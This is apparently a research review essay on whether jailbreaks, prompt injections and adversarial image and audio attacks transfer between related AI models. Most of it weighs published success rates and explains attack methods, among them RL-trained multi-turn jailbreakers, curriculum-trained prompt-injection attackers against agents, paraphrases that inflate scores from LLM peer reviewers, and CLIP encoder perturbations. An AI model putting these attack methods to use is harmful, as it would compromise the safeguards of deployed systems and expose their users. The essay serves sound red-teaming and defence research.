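In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to jailbreak other models in conversations of up to five turns. During training, it attacked a source model and received a reward when that model gave a harmful answer. The attacker transfers a trained *policy*, a way of choosing each message, rather than a fixed text. Because the policy can respond to the new victim's replies, the test is easier for the attacker than reusing a finished prompt.

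After practising on Qwen2.5-7B, the policy succeeded on 64% of 159 harmful requests against the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. It succeeded on only 43% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 45% against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues suggest that models in the same family have partly similar safety behaviour. But the gap of about 20 points compares different victims, so it may only mean that the Qwen model is softer. Their results for other policies, on the same 159 requests, make this quite likely:

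| Policy trained against | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (untrained) | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85% | 82% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 50% | 80% |

Every trained policy attacked Qwen2.5-7B easily. The policy trained against Llama did as well on it as the one trained against Qwen2.5-7B itself. Even the untrained attacker succeeded about twice as often on it as on the other two victims, though this could also be because the attack-writing model is a Qwen model too. If Qwen2.5-72B is similarly easy to attack, a shared family isn't needed to explain the 64%. No policy from outside the Qwen family was tested on the 72B model, so the victim's weakness can't be separated from a family effect.

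The results for Google's models also suggest that transfer depends more on the victim's weakness than on a shared family. A policy trained against Gemma-3-27B succeeded 76.5% of the time on that model and 80.5% of the time on the smaller Gemma-3-4B. A shared family can't explain why an attack works better on a related model than on the one it was trained against. The smaller model is probably easier to break, although with 159 requests a difference of 4 points could be chance.

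The same policy succeeded 69% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also Google models. Another policy, trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded 80% and 78% of the time, respectively. In this case, training against two models from other developers worked better than training against one Google model.

The gpt-oss models provide the best hint of a family effect in this study. Policies trained against other models succeeded only 43% and 50% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 82% for the policy trained against it, so the attacker clearly learned something specific from training on this model. That policy succeeded 75% of the time on gpt-oss-120b. If the larger model is as hard for outside policies as the smaller one, the attacker must have learned something about the family, not just one model. Testing the Llama-trained policy on gpt-oss-120b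 would settle this.

### What remains after allowing for weak victims

*JailBound*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), allows a rough correction for victim weakness. They optimised jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and then tested them on other models without adapting them. For six open models of similar size, they also report how often the prompts worked before optimisation, which gives an estimate of how vulnerable each model is. The post-optimisation rates below are averages over two versions of the method.

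| Victim | Before optimisation | After optimisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 points |
| Gemma 3 | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 points |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 points |

After optimisation, the prompts succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on the two Qwen victims and 46.5% on the four unrelated ones. This gap of about 5 points mostly disappears when each victim's starting rate is subtracted. The average gain was 24.2 points for the Qwen models and 22.7 for the others, a difference of 1.5 points. On the log-odds scale, the difference is almost zero, with an odds ratio of about 1.03. Each rate comes from 169 prompts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The largest gain was on Gemma, which is unrelated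 to the source.

Subtracting the starting rate may overcorrect slightly. A version of Qwen2.5-14B wrote the original prompts, and if they already suited Qwen victims, the subtraction would remove part of the family effect. The family label is also loose, since Qwen3.5-9B belongs to a later generation than the source model. In their study of 20 models, Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring similarity directly.

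The optimised prompts succeeded less often on three closed models: 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None is related to Qwen, so including them in the unrelated group would make the raw family effect look much larger. But Wu and colleagues point out that filters around these products and differences in size and safety training could also explain the lower rates.

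### Frontier models in September 2026

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between much newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B to write prompt injections against agents. Training directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra failed because the attacker had no successes to learn from, so they trained it first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. With ten tries for each of 560 test cases, the finished attacker succeeded at least once in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

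Practising on an OpenAI model wasn't always enough. When Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini as the first practice model, the success rate on Luna after the second stage fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. They attribute the drop to GPT-4o-mini being too easy a target to prepare the attacker for Luna. GPT-5-nano may also be more closely related to Luna than GPT-4o-mini is. Since the first practice models all came from OpenAI, these results can't separate the two explanations.

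The attacker worked on six models it had not been trained against, including Google's Gemini-3.6-flash. It succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and in 35.5% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. The attacks clearly don't depend on the victim coming from OpenAI. A family effect would produce a gap in this direction, but the 12-point difference comes from only one related and one unrelated victim, and one could be easier to attack for other reasons.

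Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on it by 47 points to 82.3%, well above the 45.0% it had reached on Terra after practising on Terra. Muse-Spark is not an especially hard victim for an attacker who can practise on it, and the lower rate before this training may reflect the lack of such practice. The rate for unchanged transfer thus understated the danger to Muse-Spark from an attacker with time to practise. The further training might have taught the attacker about Muse-Spark alone or about Meta's models in general. Researchers could test this by training the attacker against a different Meta model and then trying it on both Muse-Spark and GPT-6-Luna.

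## Does it matter whether the model writing the attack is related to the victim?

A small Qwen model learned to attack agents by writing attacks and testing them on OpenAI models, which supplied the feedback. An attack can therefore match its victim in two ways. In a *writer match*, the victim or a model from the same family wrote the attack text. In a *tuning match*, the attacker adjusted the text to the victim's own responses, so the victim is also the source model.

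Many tests use the same model to write the attacks and to tune them. Suppose a tester asks a model to write 100 attacks, keeps the 10 that work on that model, and then tries those 10 on another company's model. If they work better on the first model, it may be especially vulnerable to its own way of writing, but they would probably work better there whoever wrote them, because the tester chose them for working on that model. Separating the two explanations requires attacks written by one model and tuned using another.

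### Five writers and three reviewers

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) separated the two matches in a test of AI peer review. The victims were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each reviewing scientific papers. The same three models also wrote attacks, as did two open-weight models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The attacks only rephrased a paper's abstract to raise its score, without changing its claims. In each of 32 rounds, the attack-writing model produced eight versions and was given the reviewer's scores for the previous ones. Kaneko discarded versions that changed the meaning or read unnaturally, and kept the highest-scoring version of the rest.

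The test used 128 rejected papers for each of five conferences, whose scoring scales range from 1–5 to 0–10. Unchanged papers scored 2.7 on average. When the model writing the attack saw only the abstract, the average rose to about 4.6 for Sonnet, 4.3 for Gemini, 4.2 for GPT-4o, 3.9 for OLMo and 3.7 for Qwen. Neither OLMo nor Qwen shares a developer with any of the reviewers, so the attack can work without a related writer, although Qwen's gains at two of the conferences weren't statistically significant.

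Scores tended to be higher when the writer and reviewer were the same model. The difference was large for GPT-4o and Sonnet, and slight for Gemini. Kaneko attributes the higher scores to *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own text more highly than it deserves.

Differences in writing skill could explain part of the result, because Kaneko compares each reviewer's scores for its own abstracts with its average for several other writers. Across all reviewers, Sonnet's abstracts scored about 0.5 points above the average for the other four writers, so Sonnet would seem to favour its own writing even if it judged by the same standard as the other reviewers. GPT-4o's lead was only about 0.1 points, so its preference for its own abstracts is better evidence of bias. A cleaner comparison would leave out OLMo and Qwen. GPT-4o, Gemini and Sonnet would then each appear equally often as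 writer and as reviewer, both in reviews of their own abstracts and in reviews of each other's, and differences in skill and leniency would cancel.

The effect of tuning is clearer:

| Model | Tuned on the same reviewer | Tuned on a different reviewer | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

The gain is the increase over the original 2.7. Each row probably shows one writer's average over the three reviewers, because the scores for tuning on the same reviewer nearly equal the writers' overall averages. If so, the writer reviewed its own work in a third of the cases in each column, so self-preference can't explain the difference between the columns.

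About half of the gain remains when a different model does the reviewing. Kaneko concludes that the paraphrases exploit weaknesses the models share, rather than the peculiarities of one model. The results suggest they do both, since the other half of the gain disappears. Some of the lost half may also have been luck, because the attacker chose the best of about 256 versions using noisy scores, which favours versions that happened to get generous reviews. If the final scores include those same reviews, they overstate how well the paraphrases work on the original reviewer.

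Some of the surviving gain may also be deserved rather than the result of a weakness. A clearer abstract may merit a slightly better score, and different reviewers would then agree on it. Three human annotators confirmed that the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, but they didn't rate how clear or convincing the paraphrases were. For one conference, Kaneko found that the attacked papers scored higher than human reviewers had rated them, but those reviewers had read the original abstracts. If people reviewed both versions without knowing which was which, their scores would show how much of the gain is undeserved.

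The study can't show whether a shared model family matters when the models aren't identical, because every pair is either the same model twice or two models from different developers. GPT-4o, for instance, never reviewed abstracts by another OpenAI model, so its preference for its own writing may or may not extend to writing by related models.

### Models that attack themselves

Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, used a single model, GPT-4o, to write and select all their attacks. They exploited language models' tendency to recognise a common piece of code and assume it does what it usually does. GPT-4o wrote familiar-looking functions and introduced a small bug into each. It then tried to predict what a program containing the function would do, and the search kept only the functions that misled GPT-4o. In two versions of the search, 81 and 88 of 1,000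 attempts succeeded.

Bernstein and colleagues inserted ten of these functions into 50 short programs and asked three models for the programs' output. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 8.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.3% to 17.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 92.2% to 24.1%. Versions of the functions without the bug lowered accuracy only slightly, so the added length alone doesn't explain the drops. The attacks transferred to models from two other developers.

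The attacks affected GPT-4o most, which Bernstein and colleagues call unsurprising because it had generated them. But GPT-4o had also selected the attacks, so they could have worked best on it either because it wrote them or because they were tuned to it. Their other experiments help distinguish these explanations. They translated the functions by hand into three more programming languages and tested them on two different tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate fell when the buggy version replaced the harmless one.

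| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting output, Python (original attack) | 85 | 60 | 64 |
| Predicting output, C | 53 | 54 | 57 |
| Predicting output, Rust | 71 | 69 | 39 |
| Predicting output, Go | 59 | 64 | 49 |
| Rewriting a program | 14 | 51 | 39 |
| Summarising a web page | 65 | 51 | 45 |

GPT-4o's fall was more than 20 points larger than the others' only on the original Python task, which it had used to select the attacks. Over the other five tasks, the average fall was 52 points for GPT-4o, 58 for Claude and 46 for Gemini. If GPT-4o were especially vulnerable to its own attacks, it should have had the largest fall on most of these tasks too. Its larger fall in Python is therefore probably due to the selection. Translation may also have removed something specific to GPT-4o's style, but Bernstein and colleagues found that replacing all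 the names in the functions with random strings changed the results little.

The evidence for a common weakness is stronger, at least among models of that generation. Warning them about the attack didn't help, and their average accuracy stayed at 16.7%. But three models designed for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected most of the bugs. One attack that still worked misled Claude every time, while o3, from the same developer as GPT-4o, answered correctly about a fifth of the time. This result shows no sign of a family effect, though a single attack can't rule one out.

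In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, Perel (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini write jailbreaks against themselves and each other. The tester sent each prompt to its victim without first refining it on any model. This avoids the problem of selection, so the comparison isolates whether the writer and victim are the same model. Self-attacks and attacks on the other model each succeeded in 57 of 160 attempts (35.6%).

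In each group, each model wrote half of the attacks and was the victim of half, so differences in skill and vulnerability cancel. The estimated advantage of a model attacking itself is exactly zero. But with so few attempts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

Self-attacks did better than cross-attacks in two of the four categories, role-playing and misleading context. Perel suggests that a model knows its own language best and can therefore write stories that get past its own training. That is plausible, but each category had only 40 self-attacks and 40 cross-attacks, so differences of 20 points could be due to chance. Perel also attributes the success of the cross-attacks to the transformer architecture, but the experiment can't support this because it had no victim with a different architecture.

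### Capability has to be held fixed

An attack-writing model related to the victim may do better simply because it is more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* best indicates how large this effect can be. The study used 22 open-weight models to write attacks and 29 models as victims, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers first fine-tuned the writers to remove their safety training, because a model that refused to write attacks would look like a poor attacker. For most pairs, the writer had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and in three of the four attack methods it could adapt to the victim's replies. All the attacks were tuned on the victim itself, so a difference between writers wouldn't reflect how closely the model used for tuning matched the victim.

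The study measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A writer's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For an individual victim, what mattered was the gap between the two models' scores. If the writer answers a share a of the questions correctly and the victim a share v, the gap is

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(v / (1 − v))

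The median curve across most of the victims then predicts

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For two equally capable models, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%.

This formula contains nothing about model families, but it can produce what looks like a family effect. Take Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63%, as the victim:

| Attack-writing model | MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
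|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 25% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | 3% |

The related writer, Qwen, has a 24-point advantage over Vicuna because it is more capable. The Llama writer is unrelated to the victim, but it has nearly the same capability as Qwen and almost the same predicted success rate. A tester who compared only Qwen and Vicuna could wrongly attribute the advantage to Qwen's relation to the victim.

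The error can also hide a real advantage of being related. A model that attacks itself always has a capability gap close to zero. If the victim is a small model and the unrelated writers are much more capable, their attacks will do better than its own, even if being related helps. A tester should therefore compare related and unrelated writers of equal capability on the same victim. This holds constant both the gap and the victim's weakness, which depends on more than capability. Four early Llama models, for example, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

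A tester could use the published capability scores to find attacking models from different families with matching scores. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both scored 31%, for example, so their success could be compared on Llama and Qwen victims. If each did better than the other on victims from its own family, that would be evidence of a family effect. Testing both kinds of victim also accounts for differences in attacking skill that the scores don't capture. Such differences are likely, since success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering.

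The table of capability scores contains no attack success rates, so the test would have to combine it with the study's heatmaps, which give the rate for each pair. The study's fitted curves include no term for a shared family. With only 50 requests per pair, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a convincing result would need many matched comparisons. The family labels would also need checking, because the study treats Vicuna and Llama 2 as separate families even though the Vicuna models it used were built from Llama 2's weights.

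### When the writer is also the judge

The model writing the attack sometimes judges the results too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, each writer scored the victim's replies during the attack, although a separate judge made the final decision. When the researchers kept the writer fixed and varied the judge inside the attack, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts barely changed. But when they counted only the attempt that this judge ranked highest, success rose with the judge's capability. Using a judge related to the victim inside the attack is therefore unlikely to matter much if an independent judge later checks every attempt, but it could matter more if a study reports only the attempt that the related judge picked.

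Research on model-written tests suggests that letting a related model make the final decision is riskier. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write test questions and answer keys, and then had all seven take every test. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. On their own tests, the models' ratios were higher by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would typically score about 10% above average on the one it wrote.

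Most of this advantage came from errors in the answer keys. When a model put a wrong answer in the key, it tended to give the same wrong answer when it took the test, and got credit. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to these errors. The choice of topics contributed less, and the style of the questions least.

The same thing could happen in a jailbreak test if the judge is related to the victim. A victim might respond to a harmful request with instructions that don't work, and a judge prone to the same error might count them as useful. The measured success rate would then be too high for victims in the judge's family. This problem shouldn't arise if the judge is related only to the writer, but the judge and writer may misinterpret the attack's goal in the same way.

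An independent judge wouldn't remove all of the bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, it ranked its own first on average. It placed itself an average of 0.37 positions higher than the other models did when they wrote the texts and judged the translations. When an unrelated scoring system judged the translations instead, the advantage was about 0.15 positions, so roughly two-fifths of the bias remained.

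Xu and colleagues trace the remaining bias to repetitive, recognisable patterns in each model's texts, which made the texts easier for the same model to translate. These patterns were most pronounced in the languages the models handled least well, so the result is hard to apply to attacks in English. In widely used languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, and the bias became difficult to measure.

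In both studies, the model that wrote the test did better on it, which on a safety test would mean resisting more attacks. So these studies don't suggest that a model is especially vulnerable to attacks it wrote itself, either. A model might fail to generate the attacks that would break it, just as a model writing a translation test may leave out sentences it can't translate. In peer review, the bias helps the attacker, because a reviewer model that favours its own writing gives it a higher score. Either effect could occur with jailbreaks. The equal success rates in Perel's experiment could mean that neither exists, or that the two roughly cancel.

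A more recent study found no self-preference on average, but it tested whether models favour plans labelled as their own, which is a different question. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok design defences for seven simulated computer networks and then rate the plans on a six-point scale. They also swapped the names on the plans. Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan labelled as Claude's, and they compared its rating with the one it had given when the plan had no name on it.

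ChatGPT rated plans 0.33 points higher when they carried its own name, and Claude rated them 0.11 higher, but Gemini rated them 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The average over all 108 comparisons was zero, which could hide real preferences in opposite directions. Because the names were placed on other models' work, these figures can't show whether a model prefers work it produced itself, which is the kind of self-preference Kaneko studied.

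The anonymous ratings come closer to testing the effect of real authorship. Gemini and Grok both rated their own plans slightly higher than those of the other language models. But their plans also had the highest average ratings among the four models across all judges, so the higher ratings may reflect better plans. Comparing ratings across judges, as Awuni and colleagues did, could test this.

Other labels had a much larger effect than the models' names. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. A judge that sees which model wrote an attack, or sees a note that the attack has worked before, could be similarly biased even if it is unrelated to every other model in the test.

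## Which kind of relatedness matters: architecture, weights or training data?

Models from one family usually have several things in common, which may include their architecture, much of their training data and their developer. Comparing Llama victims with Qwen victims therefore can't show which of these helps an attack transfer. To separate them, researchers need pairs of models that differ in only one of these ways.

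Among the small language models that Chang and colleagues trained, those that shared pretrained weights agreed much more closely on jailbreaks than those that shared only pretraining data. In the first transfer experiments, sharing training data helped attacks transfer between digit classifiers more than sharing layer sizes did. Together, these results suggest that weights matter most, then data, then architecture. Experiments on larger systems make this ranking less certain, because attacks sometimes fail to transfer even between models that share most of their weights.

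### Vision-language models with shared parts

A *vision-language model* answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a small network called the connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often use ready-made encoders and language models, so models from different developers can contain identical parts.

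Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested which shared parts matter. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built by combining six language models with three choices of encoder. Each attack was a single image meant to make a model give answers that were both harmful and useful to many different requests. They calculated gradients through the whole model and used them to adjust the image's pixels until such answers became likely. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

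Every image broke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an encoder or a language model with the original model made no difference. Images optimised on eight varied models at once broke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Failures to transfer between models with the same encoder are the most informative. Training changed these models' connectors and language models but not their shared encoder, so an attack image should produce the same encoder output in each model. The attack must therefore have failed later, in the connector or the language model.

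To find out how closely related two models had to be, Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that began with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random connector weights. They then varied the training:

| How the victim's training differed from the source's | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
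| Two training stages instead of one | not given | no transfer |

The score on the source model itself was about 87.5%, so extra data weakened the attack but left much of its effect. Further training on the same data weakened it more. The remaining 10-point rise could be chance, since scores varied by about 10 points between runs even without an attack.

The two-stage result is the strangest, because the attack failed completely on a victim that had started out identical to the source. Two-stage training first changes only the connector, then changes the connector and the language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this amounts to starting the main training with a different connector. They suspect that how the connector feeds the image into the language model largely determines whether an attack transfers. If so, two models can start with nearly all the same weights and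 still not share this kind of weakness.

Attacking several near-copies at once worked much better. Schaeffer and colleagues took the nine models from these comparisons, set one aside as the victim and optimised an image on the other eight. The attack scored close to the maximum on every victim except the two-stage model. Attacks optimised on only one or two near-copies transferred less well. Attacks optimised on eight varied models had not transferred, so extra sources seem to help only if they closely resemble the victim. However, an attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial product.

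Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacks fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. A 20-token text suffix has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while the number of possible 512 × 512 pixel images has nearly two million digits. A great many images may break any given model, and the search stops at one that depends on that model's details. This would also explain why breaking eight models at once took no more steps than breaking one. Nakkiran's specially built attacks showed that even identically designed classifiers have weaknesses they don't share, and ordinary optimisation seems to have found such weaknesses here, though it wasn't designed to.

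An earlier study by Niu and colleagues reported that image jailbreaks transfer widely. Schaeffer and colleagues think looser scoring may explain why those results differ from their own. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal, and they didn't report success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues entered the prompt from one of the published successes without the image, the victim model gave almost the same harmful answer.

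### Attacks on a shared vision encoder

Newer studies do find that attacks on images transfer between models with similar encoders, but these attacks usually aim to make the model misperceive the image, for example to describe a dog as a car, rather than break its safety rules. The attacker can therefore ignore the language model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes making the image on a public encoder such as CLIP's, without querying the victim model. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar representations, and many vision-language models contain its encoder.

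Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, give a typical version of the calculation. If H(x) is the encoder's representation of an image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

cos(H(x + δ), H(x))

The attack pushes the altered image's representation as far as possible from the original's. Any language model that relies on a similar encoder then receives misleading information, whatever its own weights.

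Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, show how much a model's robustness depends on its image encoder. They gave the same language model different encoders and attacked each combination with full access to its weights. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 reduced the score on a standard measure of caption quality from 126 to 12 with CLIP's encoder, but only from 110 to 93 with an encoder trained to resist attacks. When they installed both encoders side by side, the score under attack was 18, almost as low as with CLIP alone. This suggests that two products with CLIP's encoder could share a serious weakness even if everything else about them differed, although the experiment didn't test whether attacks transfer between models.

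Sun and colleagues tested transfer directly. They trained their attack generator on a large pool of CLIP models with varied architectures and training data, then tried it on four other CLIP encoders. Averaged over seven image collections, the attacks caused errors 76.5% of the time. Their results for older methods, which use fewer source models, help show what kind of relationship matters:

| Source model of the older attack | Average success on the four CLIP encoders |
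|---|---|
| CLIP with a vision transformer (two methods) | 64% |
| CLIP with a ResNet (two methods) | 35% and 38% |
| GoogLeNet, an ordinary image classifier | 54% |

Being a CLIP model was evidently not enough to make a network a good source. Attacks from the CLIP ResNets did worse than attacks from GoogLeNet, although the GoogLeNet attack used a different method. Comparing the CLIP ResNets with the CLIP transformer is fairer because each method was used with both, and the transformer did better by 26 to 29 points. If most of the four victims were also transformers, shared architecture could explain this gap. Otherwise, the transformer is probably just a stronger source.

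A comparison in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) suggests that shared training matters more than shared architecture. Attacks made on a CLIP vision transformer disrupted the search for matching captions 84% of the time on a CLIP ResNet, but only 32% of the time on ALBEF, another model that matches images with text. ALBEF's image encoder is also a vision transformer, so the attacks transferred better to the model with the same training than to the one with the more similar architecture. However, ALBEF may just be harder to attack. Testing attacks made on ALBEF against both CLIP models would help settle this.

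Inherited weights may also lose their effect as training changes them. *VEAttack* (2025) describes attacks crafted on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, two vision-language models with heavily adapted encoders. The attacks hardly worked on other models, which the study attributes to the encoders' representations having drifted far from those of standard CLIP models. That would fit the way Schaeffer's attacks weakened with further training. But because the attacks failed on victims in general, the adapted encoders could also be weak sources for attacks on any model. Trying the attacks on a close relative of Qwen-VL would distinguish the two explanations.

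These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. A misperception attack succeeds if the encoder's output is wrong in almost any way, while a jailbreak needs an output that a particular connector and language model will turn into a harmful answer. Two models with the same encoder should therefore count as close relatives in a test of misperception, but perhaps not in a test of image jailbreaks.

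Sun and colleagues also report successful attacks on versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, so the danger extends to commercial products. These results can't show whether a shared encoder is the reason the attacks worked, because the companies don't publish their encoders' designs.

### Identical training and no transfer

Speech recognition offers a more extreme example of closely related models that don't share attacks. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, includes a test on models that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The attacker altered recordings so that one model transcribed them as a chosen phrase. None of the thousands of recordings produced that phrase on another model. Attacks also failed to transfer between models trained with the same seed, which the survey attributes to other sources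 of randomness in training.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the reason attacks rarely transfer between speech recognisers. The transfer rate between full-size recognisers was always 0%, so they built a small one that recognised the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with the same data, settings and seed, made attacks that caused one copy to output a chosen wrong number, and tested whether these attacks transferred to the other copies. Then they changed one part of the design at a time, retrained all five copies and repeated the test.

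| Design of the five copies | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| Original small recogniser | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of fixed audio filters | 60% |
| A convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
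| Four numbers in each recording instead of one | 4% |

The transfer rate ranged from 4% to 99%, even though the copies were equally closely related in every row. The recogniser's design and the difficulty of the attacker's task varied between rows. Compounding probabilities may explain why longer recordings transfer less often. If each number has a 42% chance of transferring and the chances are independent, all four will transfer 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. With the same chance per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. A 0% transfer rate for exact phrases is therefore weak evidence that two systems have different flaws, because a recording could mislead both without producing the same 15 words.

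Speaker recognition requires a much simpler output, the speaker's identity, and there the degree of relatedness does affect transfer. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) reports a 100% transfer rate between systems of the same type that differed in one setting. Against a victim with different training data, a source with the same architecture did nearly 20 points better than one with another architecture. This suggests that architecture matters as well as data, but the gap may partly reflect how strong each source's attacks were, since the comparison uses two different sources on one victim.

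Some researchers doubt that similarity between models is the main factor in speech. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the attacks that failed to transfer were too closely fitted to one model. It cites an attack designed to survive random noise, which transferred from the open-source system Kaldi to a commercial service from iFlytek. Attacks that distort the sound without optimising it for any phrase can transfer even more widely. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), distortions made on the hardest source, one of Google's speech models, worked on every other system at least 42% of the time.

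The poor transfer of attacks that force an exact phrase may also have been specific to older designs. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* shows that these attacks transfer between newer recognisers that learn first from recordings without transcripts. A shared model family could explain this if the recognisers inherited weights from the same pretrained model or learned from the same recordings. The training method could also have created the same weakness in each of them.

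### Measuring similarity between language models

If an attack that works on one model may fail on another trained identically, we can't reliably predict transfer between two models from what they have in common. Angell and colleagues compared the models' representations instead.

Their measure looks at which prompts a model represents as alike. They gave each model the same harmless prompts, recorded its internal activations at the end of each prompt and listed the prompts with the closest activations, called its *nearest neighbours*. Each entry in this list is a link from one prompt to another. The similarity of two models is

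similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour for each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about the sea | Bread recipe |

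The models differ only on the last prompt, which the first model groups by form and the second by topic. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Using only harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals from affecting the result.

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 prompts with 100 neighbours each. Few pairs of models exceeded a similarity of 0.5, at which two models share about 67 of a prompt's 100 neighbours. Two random arrangements would share about one, which gives a similarity of 0.005.

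They then compared similarity with jailbreak transfer among 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests. For each pair of models, they calculated how often a prompt that succeeded on the victim scored higher on the source than a prompt that failed on the victim. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect match 100%. They averaged the results with each model as the source and the other as the victim. This measure doesn't automatically favor easily jailbroken victims, because it depends on which prompts succeed, not on how many.

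No pair of very similar models had weak transfer by this measure, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. Similar representations may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for two models to share jailbreaks. Jailbreaks could also transfer between dissimilar models because the models share a weakness, or because some requests are easier than others.

The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. In four of those pairs, both models belong to the same family, and three of the four are between versions of Llama 70B. If these four have the highest similarity and the strongest transfer, the family label might predict transfer as well as similarity does. The useful test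 would be whether similarity still predicts transfer among the 11 pairs from different families.

The study can't isolate the effect of architecture because all 20 models are transformers of the same general type. Experiments with Go-playing programs test that effect more directly.

### Turning an unrelated model into a relative

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity between models by training student models to imitate teachers from other families. They trained Qwen-2.5 7B to imitate Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B to imitate Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B.

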